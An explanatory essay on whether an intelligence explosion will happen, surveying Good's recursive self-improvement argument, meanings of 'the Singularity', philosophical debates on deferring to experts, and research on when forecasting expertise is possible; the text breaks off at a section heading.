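# Will there be an intelligence explosion? First-principles reasoning and deference to experts

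## What is an intelligence explosion, and how can one form a view about it?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, caused by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do that work better. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the idea its name and basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Many people call the process, or its result, "the Singularity", a word with several conflicting meanings. The effects would reach well beyond computing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

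For a long time the intelligence explosion was mostly a topic for philosophers, futurists and science-fiction writers. In late 2026 it is a more immediate question, because AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and coding is a good part of the work of building AI. Some well-known people have also publicly shortened their timelines, meaning their probability distributions over the date when AI reaches some stated milestone. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is a prominent defender of long timelines. Philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) gave Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work as 2045. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Patel had announced two weeks earlier that he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI to match the best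 human AI researchers within a couple of years.

### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) added in *The Singularity* that if people designed the first such machine, then it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same is true of each successor, so if each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

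Good also answered B. V. Bowden's objection, made on British television in August 1962, that there was no reason to build a machine as intelligent as a man because making human brains the usual way is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. The factor of two is a guess, not based on any calculation.

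A larger gap is that the definition allows for a machine that improves on itself only a little, with its successor improving even less. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, but the modern debate is largely about whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next.

Good also asked for more than the argument needs, because the machine doesn't have to beat people at everything. Chalmers restated the argument without using the word "intelligence". His version starts with a capacity G, where an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems that have G. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and G goes along with another capacity, H, that people care about, then both G and H will explode unless something interferes. Chalmers's example of G is programming ability, and his example of H is some specific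 kind of reasoning.

This version is more useful for judging present-day AI because it concerns only skill at building AI, not other abilities such as writing good novels. It also supports narrower conclusions, since an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in medicine or wisdom only if those abilities rise with it. Chalmers thought scientific skill might well rise too, but was less sure about happiness.

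### What people mean by "the Singularity"

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into this discussion in a 1983 magazine article and returned to it ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treats greater-than-human intelligence as the essential feature of the event and AI as only one way to get there. Computer networks might "wake up", people and computers might become very closely linked, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge used Good's loop to explain why progress would then run away, but "singularity" itself refers to a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

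In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) instead used "singularity" to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He extrapolated from past trends, holding that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. By his estimate, the whole twentieth century achieved about as much as twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, the twenty after that only seven, and the twenty-first century as a whole would contain on the order of 20,000 years of progress. In his account, growth never becomes infinite, and it looks like a rupture only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

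As Fisher and Severini (2025) explain in *Making AI Inevitable*, Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but a steeper one takes over, so progress across the whole succession stays exponential. He dates the Singularity to the mid-2040s and describes it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence. He expects enhanced minds to keep enhancing themselves. But his curve was already rising before computers existed (his charts go back to the origin of life), so in his account AI that designs AI continues the trend rather than starting it.

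Chalmers found three senses in use. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to consequences that nobody can predict. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. It sounds absurd, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next one year, the next six months:

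2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many generations fit into four years. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level too. As Chalmers says, this is physically impossible, though machines might still improve a great deal before they reach a physical limit. He uses "singularity" in a moderate sense to mean Good's loop, with or without faster hardware or growth to infinity. "Intelligence explosion" usually means the same thing.

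These forecasts can't all be right, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He considered someone who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This is sensible on Kurzweil's view. It is hopeless on the strong form of Vinge's view, because it means guessing what a smarter mind will do. It is wrong on the strong form of Good's view, because progress would speed up once the minds doing the research ran at the speed of transistors. So if AI progress stayed on one smooth exponential well after AI had taken over AI research, that would fit Kurzweil's view and count against Good's.

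### Four questions that people run together

"Will there be a Singularity?" combines at least four questions: whether an explosion is possible, whether it will happen, when it will start, and how fast and how large it will be.

Chalmers's version of the argument goes from AI (at least as intelligent as an average human) to AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and then to AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse). Each step has two qualifications, one about time and one that reads "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. With both qualifications, the conclusion is roughly that an explosion is possible.

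Whether an intelligence explosion will happen also depends on the defeaters. A person can accept every step of the argument and still expect a nuclear war or an enforced ban to prevent it. Vinge thought no ban would hold, because automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a country that outlawed it would only ensure that someone else got it first. His claim is about politics, so skill in computer science does little to settle it.

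When an intelligence explosion might happen is a separate question. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his ability to predict dates but not against the argument about the loop. Chalmers defended the same loop with a much longer timeline. In 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

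A single year is a poor summary of what a forecaster believes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is a leading figure among those with short timelines. Forethought's essay gives his probability distribution for when AI will be able to match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27 per cent chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

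*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by what has to improve to keep AI progress accelerating. In a software explosion, better software alone is enough. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs better chip production too. The delays involved differ greatly, since training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory. An economy can also grow very fast without an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of scanned human brains as workers. The world economy in that model doubles within months, although nobody in it is smarter than a human.

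Two people can predict the same date for human-level AI and still disagree widely about what happens next. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI by 2030. Kokotajlo's median is also 2030, for a somewhat more demanding milestone. But Kurzweil then expects about fifteen more years of exponential growth before the Singularity, and the arrival of human-level AI doesn't change the growth curve. In *AI 2027*, as Forethought's essay summarizes it, a company recklessly starts recursive self-improvement, and the acceleration comes at about the same time as the milestone.

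### Two ways of forming a view

A non-specialist can answer these questions by first-principles reasoning or by deference. First-principles reasoning means working out a forecast oneself from the mechanism and the evidence, without counting who believes what. For example, someone might read Good and decide that the gains would shrink with each generation. Deference means adopting someone's view, or moving towards it, because they hold it and not because one has checked their reasons, as when someone lowers their estimate because a well-informed friend is doubtful.

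First-principles reasoning can be based on evidence, and it can take an inside or an outside view. Taking an inside view means forecasting from the details of the case, such as how much of AI research AI can do now and what holds up the rest. Taking an outside view means forecasting from how often similar cases turned out a given way. Chalmers noted, for example, that the history of AI is a long series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, which could inform an outside view. Neither approach is deference, because both rely on what has happened rather than on what people think.

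Most people combine first-principles reasoning with deference, and it helps to know in what proportion. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) distinguishes an independent impression from an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe if they gave no weight to what others believe, though they may still use other people's reasons. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. Suppose a reader works through the arguments and arrives at a 60 per cent chance of an explosion by 2040, then learns that several people with better track records say 20 per cent. The reader's independent impression is still 60 per cent, but their all-things-considered view might be 35 per cent.

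Aird tries to keep track of independent impressions separately from beliefs that take other people's views into account, and to feel comfortable reporting an independent impression even when better-informed people disagree. This is useful because if ten people each shift towards the others' views and report only the result, a listener hears ten opinions that agree and can't tell whether ten people looked at the evidence or two did.

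Anyone who wants to defer also has to choose whom to defer to. At least five groups have some claim to be the experts here:

- Machine-learning academics do the research in universities and publish it at the field's main conferences, where organisers of large surveys find most of their respondents.
- Staff of frontier AI companies build the most capable systems and see unreleased models and internal data, and many of them own shares in the outcome.
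- Economists of growth study how research effort turns into new technology and output, which is the relationship that an explosion would have to change.
- Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions with short horizons.
- Specialist AI forecasters, such as Kokotajlo and Erdil, make the pace of AI progress and its consequences their main subject.

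The groups overlap. Fisher and Severini mention Geoffrey Hinton, who helped set off the AI boom of the 2010s while at the University of Toronto, joined Google in 2013 and left ten years later over fears about where AI was going. They also report that Hinton said he worries more than the optimists because of temperament, describing himself as "mildly depressed".

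## Why defer to experts at all, and when does the case for it fail?

Choosing between academics, company staff, economists and forecasters only matters if there is a good reason to defer to any of them. Good's argument is short enough for a careful reader to follow, so why not decide for yourself whether it works? Philosophers have long debated whether to defer to experts or judge their arguments directly, mostly using examples from medicine, physics and politics.

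### Why checking for oneself can make things worse

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, that nuclear power plants aren't safe enough. He could look into any one of them, but not all. He argues that if such beliefs are rational, it is because a person can have good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons. A patient may know nothing about cardiology but know that the cardiologist has spent years on it. The chain of people relying on one another can be long, as when one doctor recommends another, but it has to end with someone who has the evidence.

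Hardwig held that the patient has evidence only about the doctor, not about the heart. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of the later literature, Worsnip finds this notion of evidence too restrictive, because a reliable person's word is itself evidence that what they say is true. Worsnip's view suits forecasting better, because it lets us ask how strong the evidence from an expert's opinion is and how far it should move a probability.

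Hardwig also makes the stronger claim that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layperson may misjudge the evidence or fail to understand it. They can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is any good, so a layperson may have to accept that one fails even though it still seems right. Experts are in the same position outside their own specialty. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years just collecting the data. Many authors on such a paper won't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

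He allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has an interest in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. These charges matter more when an outsider makes them, because an outsider can't test a biased expert's argument on its merits as a colleague can. So the shares that many AI company employees own are a bigger problem for the general reader than for a rival researcher.

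*Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer 2005) compares three methods for an ordinary person with no special advantages. "Credulity" means finding out what most experts think and believing it. "Critical Thinking" means assessing the arguments oneself and giving no weight to who holds them. "Skepticism" means suspending judgement at once.

If the experts agree, a critical thinker will agree with them and gain nothing, disagree and probably be wrong, or reach no view and miss a belief that was probably true. If the experts are split, people with more knowledge and more time have failed to settle the question, so an amateur's answer isn't worth much either, and Skepticism is the better choice. Critical Thinking is never the best choice. Huemer compares it to using a measuring device that is right 60 per cent of the time when another is right 80 per cent of the time.

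He adds a puzzle for teachers who tell students to think for themselves. If an undergraduate who had passed a course in critical thinking studied a hard question in ethics and brought the professor an answer, the professor wouldn't adopt it on the student's word. But if the student's critical thinking isn't reliable enough to convince the professor, it is hard to see why the student should trust the answer.

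Huemer argues against combining the experts' opinions with one's own assessment. He says one's own assessment deserves less weight than a single typical expert's, so among many experts it barely changes the total. Because people tend to give their own impressions far too much weight, he thinks the small gain isn't worth the risk. He offers no measurement of this tendency. A person who writes down their independent impression and their all-things-considered view separately, as Aird does, can at least see how much the first has influenced the second.

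Huemer defines experts as intelligent, well informed and long acquainted with the issue, so a famous professor who has never thought hard about recursive self-improvement isn't one. He also treats belief as all or nothing, but forecasting the date of an intelligence explosion requires probabilities. Nobody can suspend judgement about the date by answering 50 per cent to every question, because 50 per cent for an explosion by 2030 and 50 per cent for one by 2040 imply no chance of one in between. Someone choosing a degree or drafting a law needs some probability distribution over dates, and when the experts disagree, Skepticism can only mean a wide one.

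Huemer says non-experts should think for themselves when a question isn't very hard for someone who tries, but many of the experts, perhaps because of bias, haven't seriously tried. The possibility of expert bias isn't enough, because ordinary people can be biased too. According to *critical thinking* (2020), a blogger's summary of the published paper, he also concedes that a person may need critical thinking to identify the experts.

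Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the "pre-emption" thesis that when a person defers to an authority, the authority's belief replaces the person's other reasons rather than adding to them. On this view, a person should treat somebody as an authority after conscientiously judging that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out themselves. Because that judgement is the person's own, Zagzebski thinks deference is compatible with intellectual autonomy.

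*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that pre-emption goes most wrong when the two people already agree. A student who has understood a proof, for example, would have to replace the proof with the fact that the professor believes the theorem. Worsnip reports another objection, from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, that people need their own reasons to reject an authority's obviously absurd claim. Worsnip thinks this objection has more force against deferring to a single expert than to a consensus, because scientific truths can be very counter-intuitive. An intelligence explosion can also sound absurd, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it if a real consensus of experts expects one.

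### How much weight one's own opinion should keep

Most advisers are neither authorities nor fools. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, works out what to do with the ones in between, starting from complete deference. Suppose he defers completely to a weather forecaster. On learning that her probabilities are P′, he adopts them for any claim H about the weather:

P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H)

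Now suppose he knows something that she doesn't, X: he has been secretly seeding the clouds. Her 5 per cent chance of rain is too low, but he can still use her judgement by asking what she would think if she knew:

P(H | her probabilities are P′) = P′(H | X)

The experts who answered an old AI survey didn't know what has happened since, so a reader who wants to defer to them needs to estimate what they would say today.

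Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his weather forecaster were confident that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she was crazy. But he argues for giving equal weight to the view of a "peer", an adviser one considers exactly as good a judge as oneself. His example is two friends who consider each other peers and disagree about which horse won a race. If one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent sure of being right, then after a hundred such disagreements that friend could conclude, without ever learning a result, that they had been right about seventy times and were clearly the better judge. That conclusion is absurd, so the friend should have been only 50 per cent sure each time. More generally, Elga thinks one should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely one thought it, before working through the question, that the adviser would be right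 if the two disagreed.

This seems to mean giving up every controversial opinion, because intelligent people disagree about all of them. Elga replies that most opponents don't count as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann instead treats all these questions as one large disagreement, Elga says, she has to set aside so much of her outlook that she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's judgement, and the rule gives no answer.

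Beliefs about an intelligence explosion come in clusters too. Someone who expects one may well disagree with a sceptic about how fast research gets harder and how far present methods can go. Under Elga's rule, each can count those supposed errors against the other's judgement, and neither has to change their view much. That is consistent, but it doesn't help an onlooker, who needs a sign of good judgement that both sides would accept, such as how their past predictions turned out.

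*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) leaves much less room for discounting opponents. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases, one's own conviction should count for no more than that of one other peer. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have told each other everything they know about a tree. Adam thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. An outsider who knew only this would say 60. Adam should say 60 too, however convincing he finds the shape of the leaves, because his 80 already reflects that evidence. If he averaged the 60 with his own 80 and said 70, he would be giving his opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

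The argument gets stronger with more people. If individual guesses scatter around the truth, the typical error of their average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses, so with 100 guesses it is ten times smaller. But errors only cancel if they fall in different directions, and a mistake that everyone makes stays in the average. When the others are real experts, Lewis doesn't recommend giving a layperson's view the same weight as theirs. He compares the layperson to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, since someone who can read the clock learns practically nothing more from the sundial.

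Lewis's most useful contribution is to ask people who dismiss experts, "How are you better?" A poor record of prediction only brings experts down to the level of a critic who has no record, and they may still know more. If ideology biases professional economists, it can also bias amateur ones. Even if one group of experts is hopeless, another group, perhaps intelligent outsiders who have thought a lot about the subject, may still be better than the critic. Someone who believes they have an argument the experts have missed can test it by making it public and seeing how many of them change their minds.

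Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, objects that not everyone believes the equal weight view, so those who do should become less confident of it. Huemer faced a similar objection, since most experts on reasoning seem to recommend critical thinking. He replied that he was writing for those experts, who can't settle the matter by consulting expert opinion until enough of them have examined his argument. His reply is fair, but it concedes that somebody has to examine the argument.

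### Whether the field rewards people for being right

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that whether to defer to experts should depend on how their field works. He wouldn't try to predict a large company's share price over the next few months better than the stock market does. Firms pay very able people a lot to get such prices right, those people soon find out whether they did, and anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, which also corrects it.

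The Bank of Japan was different. In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky had called its monetary policy deranged, and a friend asked how he could know that. He answered that the bank's governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and that nobody outside the bank could fix the policy or profit from knowing it was wrong. A mistake could therefore persist, and a careful amateur who read the right economics bloggers could know about it. Less than a month after the exchange, the bank set out to double the money supply. Real growth was then 2.3 per cent, after a downward trend.

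The example supports less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky was still deferring to a well-chosen group of experts. He trusted economists whose earlier predictions he had seen come true instead of working out monetary policy for himself, and he later found that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism. He calls the example cherry-picked and mentions two cases that went the other way. He had endorsed a contrarian theory of obesity and turned out to be badly wrong, and the same friend had won money from him by betting that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

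In a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, Yudkowsky recommends building an explicit theory of each field and adjusting it against experience, and he admits that he has both overrated and underrated American doctors. So a person who overrules experts on these grounds has to show that the field rewards something other than truth, and that they can tell such a field from a healthy one. Lewis's question still applies. But Yudkowsky identifies a gap in the case for deference. Huemer and Lewis assume that intelligence and long study make experts more reliable than other people, and that may not happen in a field where nobody finds out who was right.

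### What happens when everyone defers

When people defer to one another, the group loses information. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if the members of a group judge independently and each is more likely than not to choose the right one of two answers, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Members who merely copy one another don't increase that chance. Worsnip describes two further problems with deference. A society in which nobody challenges the consensus will be slow to find its mistakes, and people who always defer get no practice in the thinking that might eventually let them judge for themselves.

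None of this means that a person becomes more accurate by refusing to defer. As Worsnip notes, some of the harm appears only when many people defer, and it is controversial whether long-run benefits to knowledge affect what one person should believe now. Lewis offers a practical answer using Aird's distinction under another name. People should report their independent impressions, so that listeners can combine them with others without counting anyone twice, and use their all-things-considered views for their own decisions. This answers most of the objection, provided that the speaker has thought enough to form an independent impression.

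### The same dispute about AI timelines

In 2026 Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued that superforecasters' opinions about AI should move other people's hardly at all. He listed four main reasons for deferring to somebody:

- They have a visibly good record in exactly the domain in question.
- Their field selects strongly for people who are right, as mathematics does, because others can check the results.
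- They consistently make correct arguments about the subject.
- They are much more intelligent than the listener and are probably being honest.

Larsen thinks superforecasters fail on every count. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and they are selected much less rigorously than mathematicians. The few he has talked to seemed sensible but didn't know much about AI. He sees no more reason to defer to them for their intelligence than to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test. A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus agreed, and had often found that professional forecasters knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI will transform society and had no interest in them.

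One critic accepted that the benchmark record counts against superforecasters and in favour of specialists such as Larsen and Kokotajlo, but questioned how much. The future of AI depends on the technology, its regulation and how quickly people adopt it, and nobody has a proven record across all three. The critic also thought that people move too easily from "there are no clear experts" to trusting their own view. Larsen's reasoning also looked partly circular, because he dismissed the superforecasters for reasoning badly about AI but drew his standard of good reasoning from his own views about AI.

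Larsen denied this. He said that good arguments are one of the proper reasons to defer to somebody, and that listeners can only judge arguments using their own judgment. He thought much of the disagreement was about which past cases to compare AI with, and he saw AI as more like a new species than a normal technology.

In Elga's horse race example, a friend becomes sure of being the better judge without hearing a single result. Larsen would be doing the same if he counted every disagreement about AI as a mistake by the superforecasters. The benchmark record is better evidence, because the results are in and both sides can see who was closer. An onlooker should therefore take the record seriously, and give much less weight to Larsen's low opinion of the superforecasters' arguments, unless the onlooker can judge those arguments too. The exchange didn't settle how far skill at predicting benchmark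 scores carries over to predicting an intelligence explosion.

Another post from 2026, "Why should I have opinions about AI timelines?", describes the half-joking idea of assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result. The reasoning was that Kokotajlo and other forecasters had spent thousands more hours on the subject and must already have considered anything a newcomer might think of. Even for someone determined to defer, rolling the die is a mistake, because the average of the six forecasts can be expected to do at least as well as one picked at random, and usually better.

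The writer stopped deferring to experts for other reasons. A person who has only copied a forecast doesn't know which news should change it. There is also no neutral way to defer, because choosing whom to trust means deciding what to value, such as superforecasters' calibration and track record or company leaders' inside information. But a completely independent view of AI timelines isn't a serious alternative. Taken literally, it would mean ignoring all existing forecasts, learning machine learning from scratch and building one's own model of trends in computing, which nobody proposes.

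### Four conditions for deferring

Taken together, these arguments suggest four conditions under which a non-specialist does well to defer.

To begin with, the non-specialist must be able to identify the experts. Hardwig says outright that rational deference is impossible otherwise, and Worsnip explains why this is difficult. If an expert is anyone with the public status of one, then experts are easy to find but may be unreliable. If an expert is someone with a record of being right, then experts deserve trust but are hard to find, because checking their answers seems to take the very knowledge that the non-specialist lacks. (The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed tests for choosing between rival experts.)

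The experts must also have shown skill at this kind of question. Huemer's comparison works only if the experts are the more accurate device, and a device that measures one thing well may be useless for another. Worsnip mentions "epistemic trespassing", the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term for experts claiming authority outside their field. Training a large AI model, explaining economic growth and forecasting an election all take skill, but none is the same task as forecasting an intelligence explosion, so somebody has to show that the skill carries over. Quick, clear feedback, as in Yudkowsky's stock market example, helps people acquire such a skill and helps outsiders see who has it.

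Experts' opinions must also be reasonably independent. Otherwise their errors don't cancel, and a large majority may be little better evidence than one person's guess. Complete independence is unrealistic, since experts read and talk to one another. But Worsnip cites Lackey's point that experts usually do some checking before they pass on a colleague's view, so each of them adds some evidence. Agreement on a date counts for more when experts reached it from different evidence than when they read the same report.

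Finally, the experts should broadly agree. Otherwise there is no single view to adopt, and picking the experts one likes is a way of believing what one already wanted to. The agreement has to be about the question at hand. If experts agree that an intelligence explosion is possible but differ by decades about when it would start, a reader can defer to them on the possibility but not on the date.

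When a condition for deference fails, the experts deserve less weight, but the reader's own opinion doesn't automatically deserve more. If people who have studied a question for years disagree about it or have predicted poorly, a likely explanation is that the question is hard, for the reader as well. The reader should therefore spread much of the weight taken from the experts across a wider range of answers.

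## What makes a judgement about this qualified?

People can spend decades at a task without getting better at it, so a long career in AI doesn't by itself qualify anyone to forecast an intelligence explosion. Psychologists have a fairly good idea of which kinds of experience do produce skill.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein approached this question from opposite directions. Klein's colleagues studied highly skilled experts, such as nurses who could tell that a newborn in intensive care had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Kahneman studied experts' mistakes, including his own. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

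Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuitive expertise but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that skilled intuition requires a regular environment, where what an expert can observe now has a stable connection with what happens later, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions, because a building usually shows some sign before it collapses and a commander sees many fires. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

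Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found that they predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because history on that scale is too complex for anyone to forecast. If an intelligence explosion is that kind of event, nobody is qualified to predict it, however much they know.

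Experts also tend to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others. An auditor may be very good at checking accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical. It leads to overconfidence because plentiful feedback on short-term tasks makes people feel competent at long-term ones, where feedback is slow and hard to interpret. Similarly, an AI researcher can learn within days whether a change to a model helped, but may never have had a ten-year forecast tested. The researcher's confidence doesn't indicate whether such a forecast is right, since correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same.

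These findings concern intuition, and a forecaster can use an explicit model instead. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgement with simple formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in 65. But building such a formula requires stable conditions and data on similar past cases, and nobody has data on past intelligence explosions.

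### Ten features of the task

Psychologists had reached such different verdicts on experts partly because they studied different professions. According to Shanteau's *Competence in experts* (1992), the sceptics had mostly studied fields concerned with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while psychologists with a higher opinion of experts had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. Shanteau found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. He then looked for features of the work that distinguished the two groups.

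In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) drew on this research to list ten features, and applied the list to predicting the date of human-level AI. The only clearly favourable feature was that people expect and allow some errors. They worried most about the lack of feedback, because an expert predicting a machine that had never existed had only untested impressions to go on. The 95 dated predictions they analysed looked as poor as the list suggested they would.

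Unlike in 2012, forecasters can now practise by predicting AI milestones whose outcomes will be known within months. The table applies the ten features to both those milestones and an intelligence explosion.

| Feature that favours skill | AI milestones a few months away | An intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| The subject stays the same | No, new models keep changing it | No |
| The judgement is about things, not behaviour | Partly, since companies choose what to train for | Partly, since investors and governments matter too |
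| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Mostly, if the milestone is a published score | No, they dispute what would count as one |
| The problem is fairly predictable | Partly, while trends hold | Unknown, since the question is whether trends will break |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes | No |
| Feedback is available | Yes | Only on the early steps |
| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | Partly, with guesses for some of the inputs |
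| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but the parts affect one another |
| Decision aids are common | Yes, including AI forecasters | A few models, none tested on a real case |

Feedback and repetition have improved the most. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, publishes predictions and scores them a year later. One of its predictions for 2027 is that an autonomous team of AI systems will choose its own research agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. That is close to the mechanism of an intelligence explosion, and it will soon be clear whether the prediction was right.

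Decision aids have improved too. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI forecasting systems would match the best human forecasters in about six months. But these systems will have practised on the same short-range questions as the humans, so the problem in the right-hand column also applies to them.

Feedback on the early steps can also be hard to interpret. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools and contributed to *AI 2027*, checked that scenario after six months. It found light evidence for its original view that AI research would take much longer to run away than it does in the scenario. It also struggled to tell how much the scenario's other forecasters had changed their minds, because it wasn't always clear which event their new dates referred to. Six months of data can't provide much evidence about a process that one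 side expects to be slow at first and then sudden, and forecasters can't learn from the result if they never specify the event they are predicting.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well. Moore's law, for example, held for decades because many engineers' efforts averaged out to a steady trend. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem in mathematics, and noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. A forecaster who extends present trends to an intelligence explosion is treating it as grind, and so has to argue that it needs no new insight.

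### Does a field of experts exist?

In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky (2021), then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that nobody's job or credential made them an expert on when transformative AI would arrive. He used "transformative" to mean powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The reports he had commissioned or gathered on the question drew on AI, neuroscience, growth economics, history, philosophy and probability, and no single discipline covered all of these.

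He rejected leaving the question to AI researchers, which he compared to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. People who build a technology know part of the picture, but forecasting its effects is a different activity. He also doubted that the question suited a university department, because it was more like predicting who will win an election than like studying how governments work.

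Karnofsky didn't think people should wait for a field to appear. He argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had started rising only recently and climate science didn't exist yet, it would be a bad idea to do nothing for decades while the science developed. He accepted that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, and hoped that publishing the arguments would attract people who could refute them. This is a good case for taking the question seriously without a consensus, but not for trusting any particular answer.

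His description is no longer quite true. Forethought is a research institute with the intelligence explosion as a main subject, and in the summer of 2026 it released podcast episodes on questions as specific as whether large donors should save their money for one. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, company staff, policy experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth round. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports an earlier round, which asked about AI's effect on AI research because some experts expect that effect to cause an explosion in capabilities.

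But the field is very small. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote the scenario because hardly anyone else had tried to play events through to the end plausibly, which he found "kind of crazy". Three people worked on it full time. Most members of the forecasting panel are experts in something else and answer questions about AI's future when asked.

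By late 2026 the field has specialists, institutions and regular surveys, none of which Karnofsky could point to on any scale in 2021. It still has no recognised training, no agreed method and no long record on the main question. Its members have thought about the subject a great deal, which most famous AI scientists have not, but that doesn't show that they are right.

### Which group knows which part

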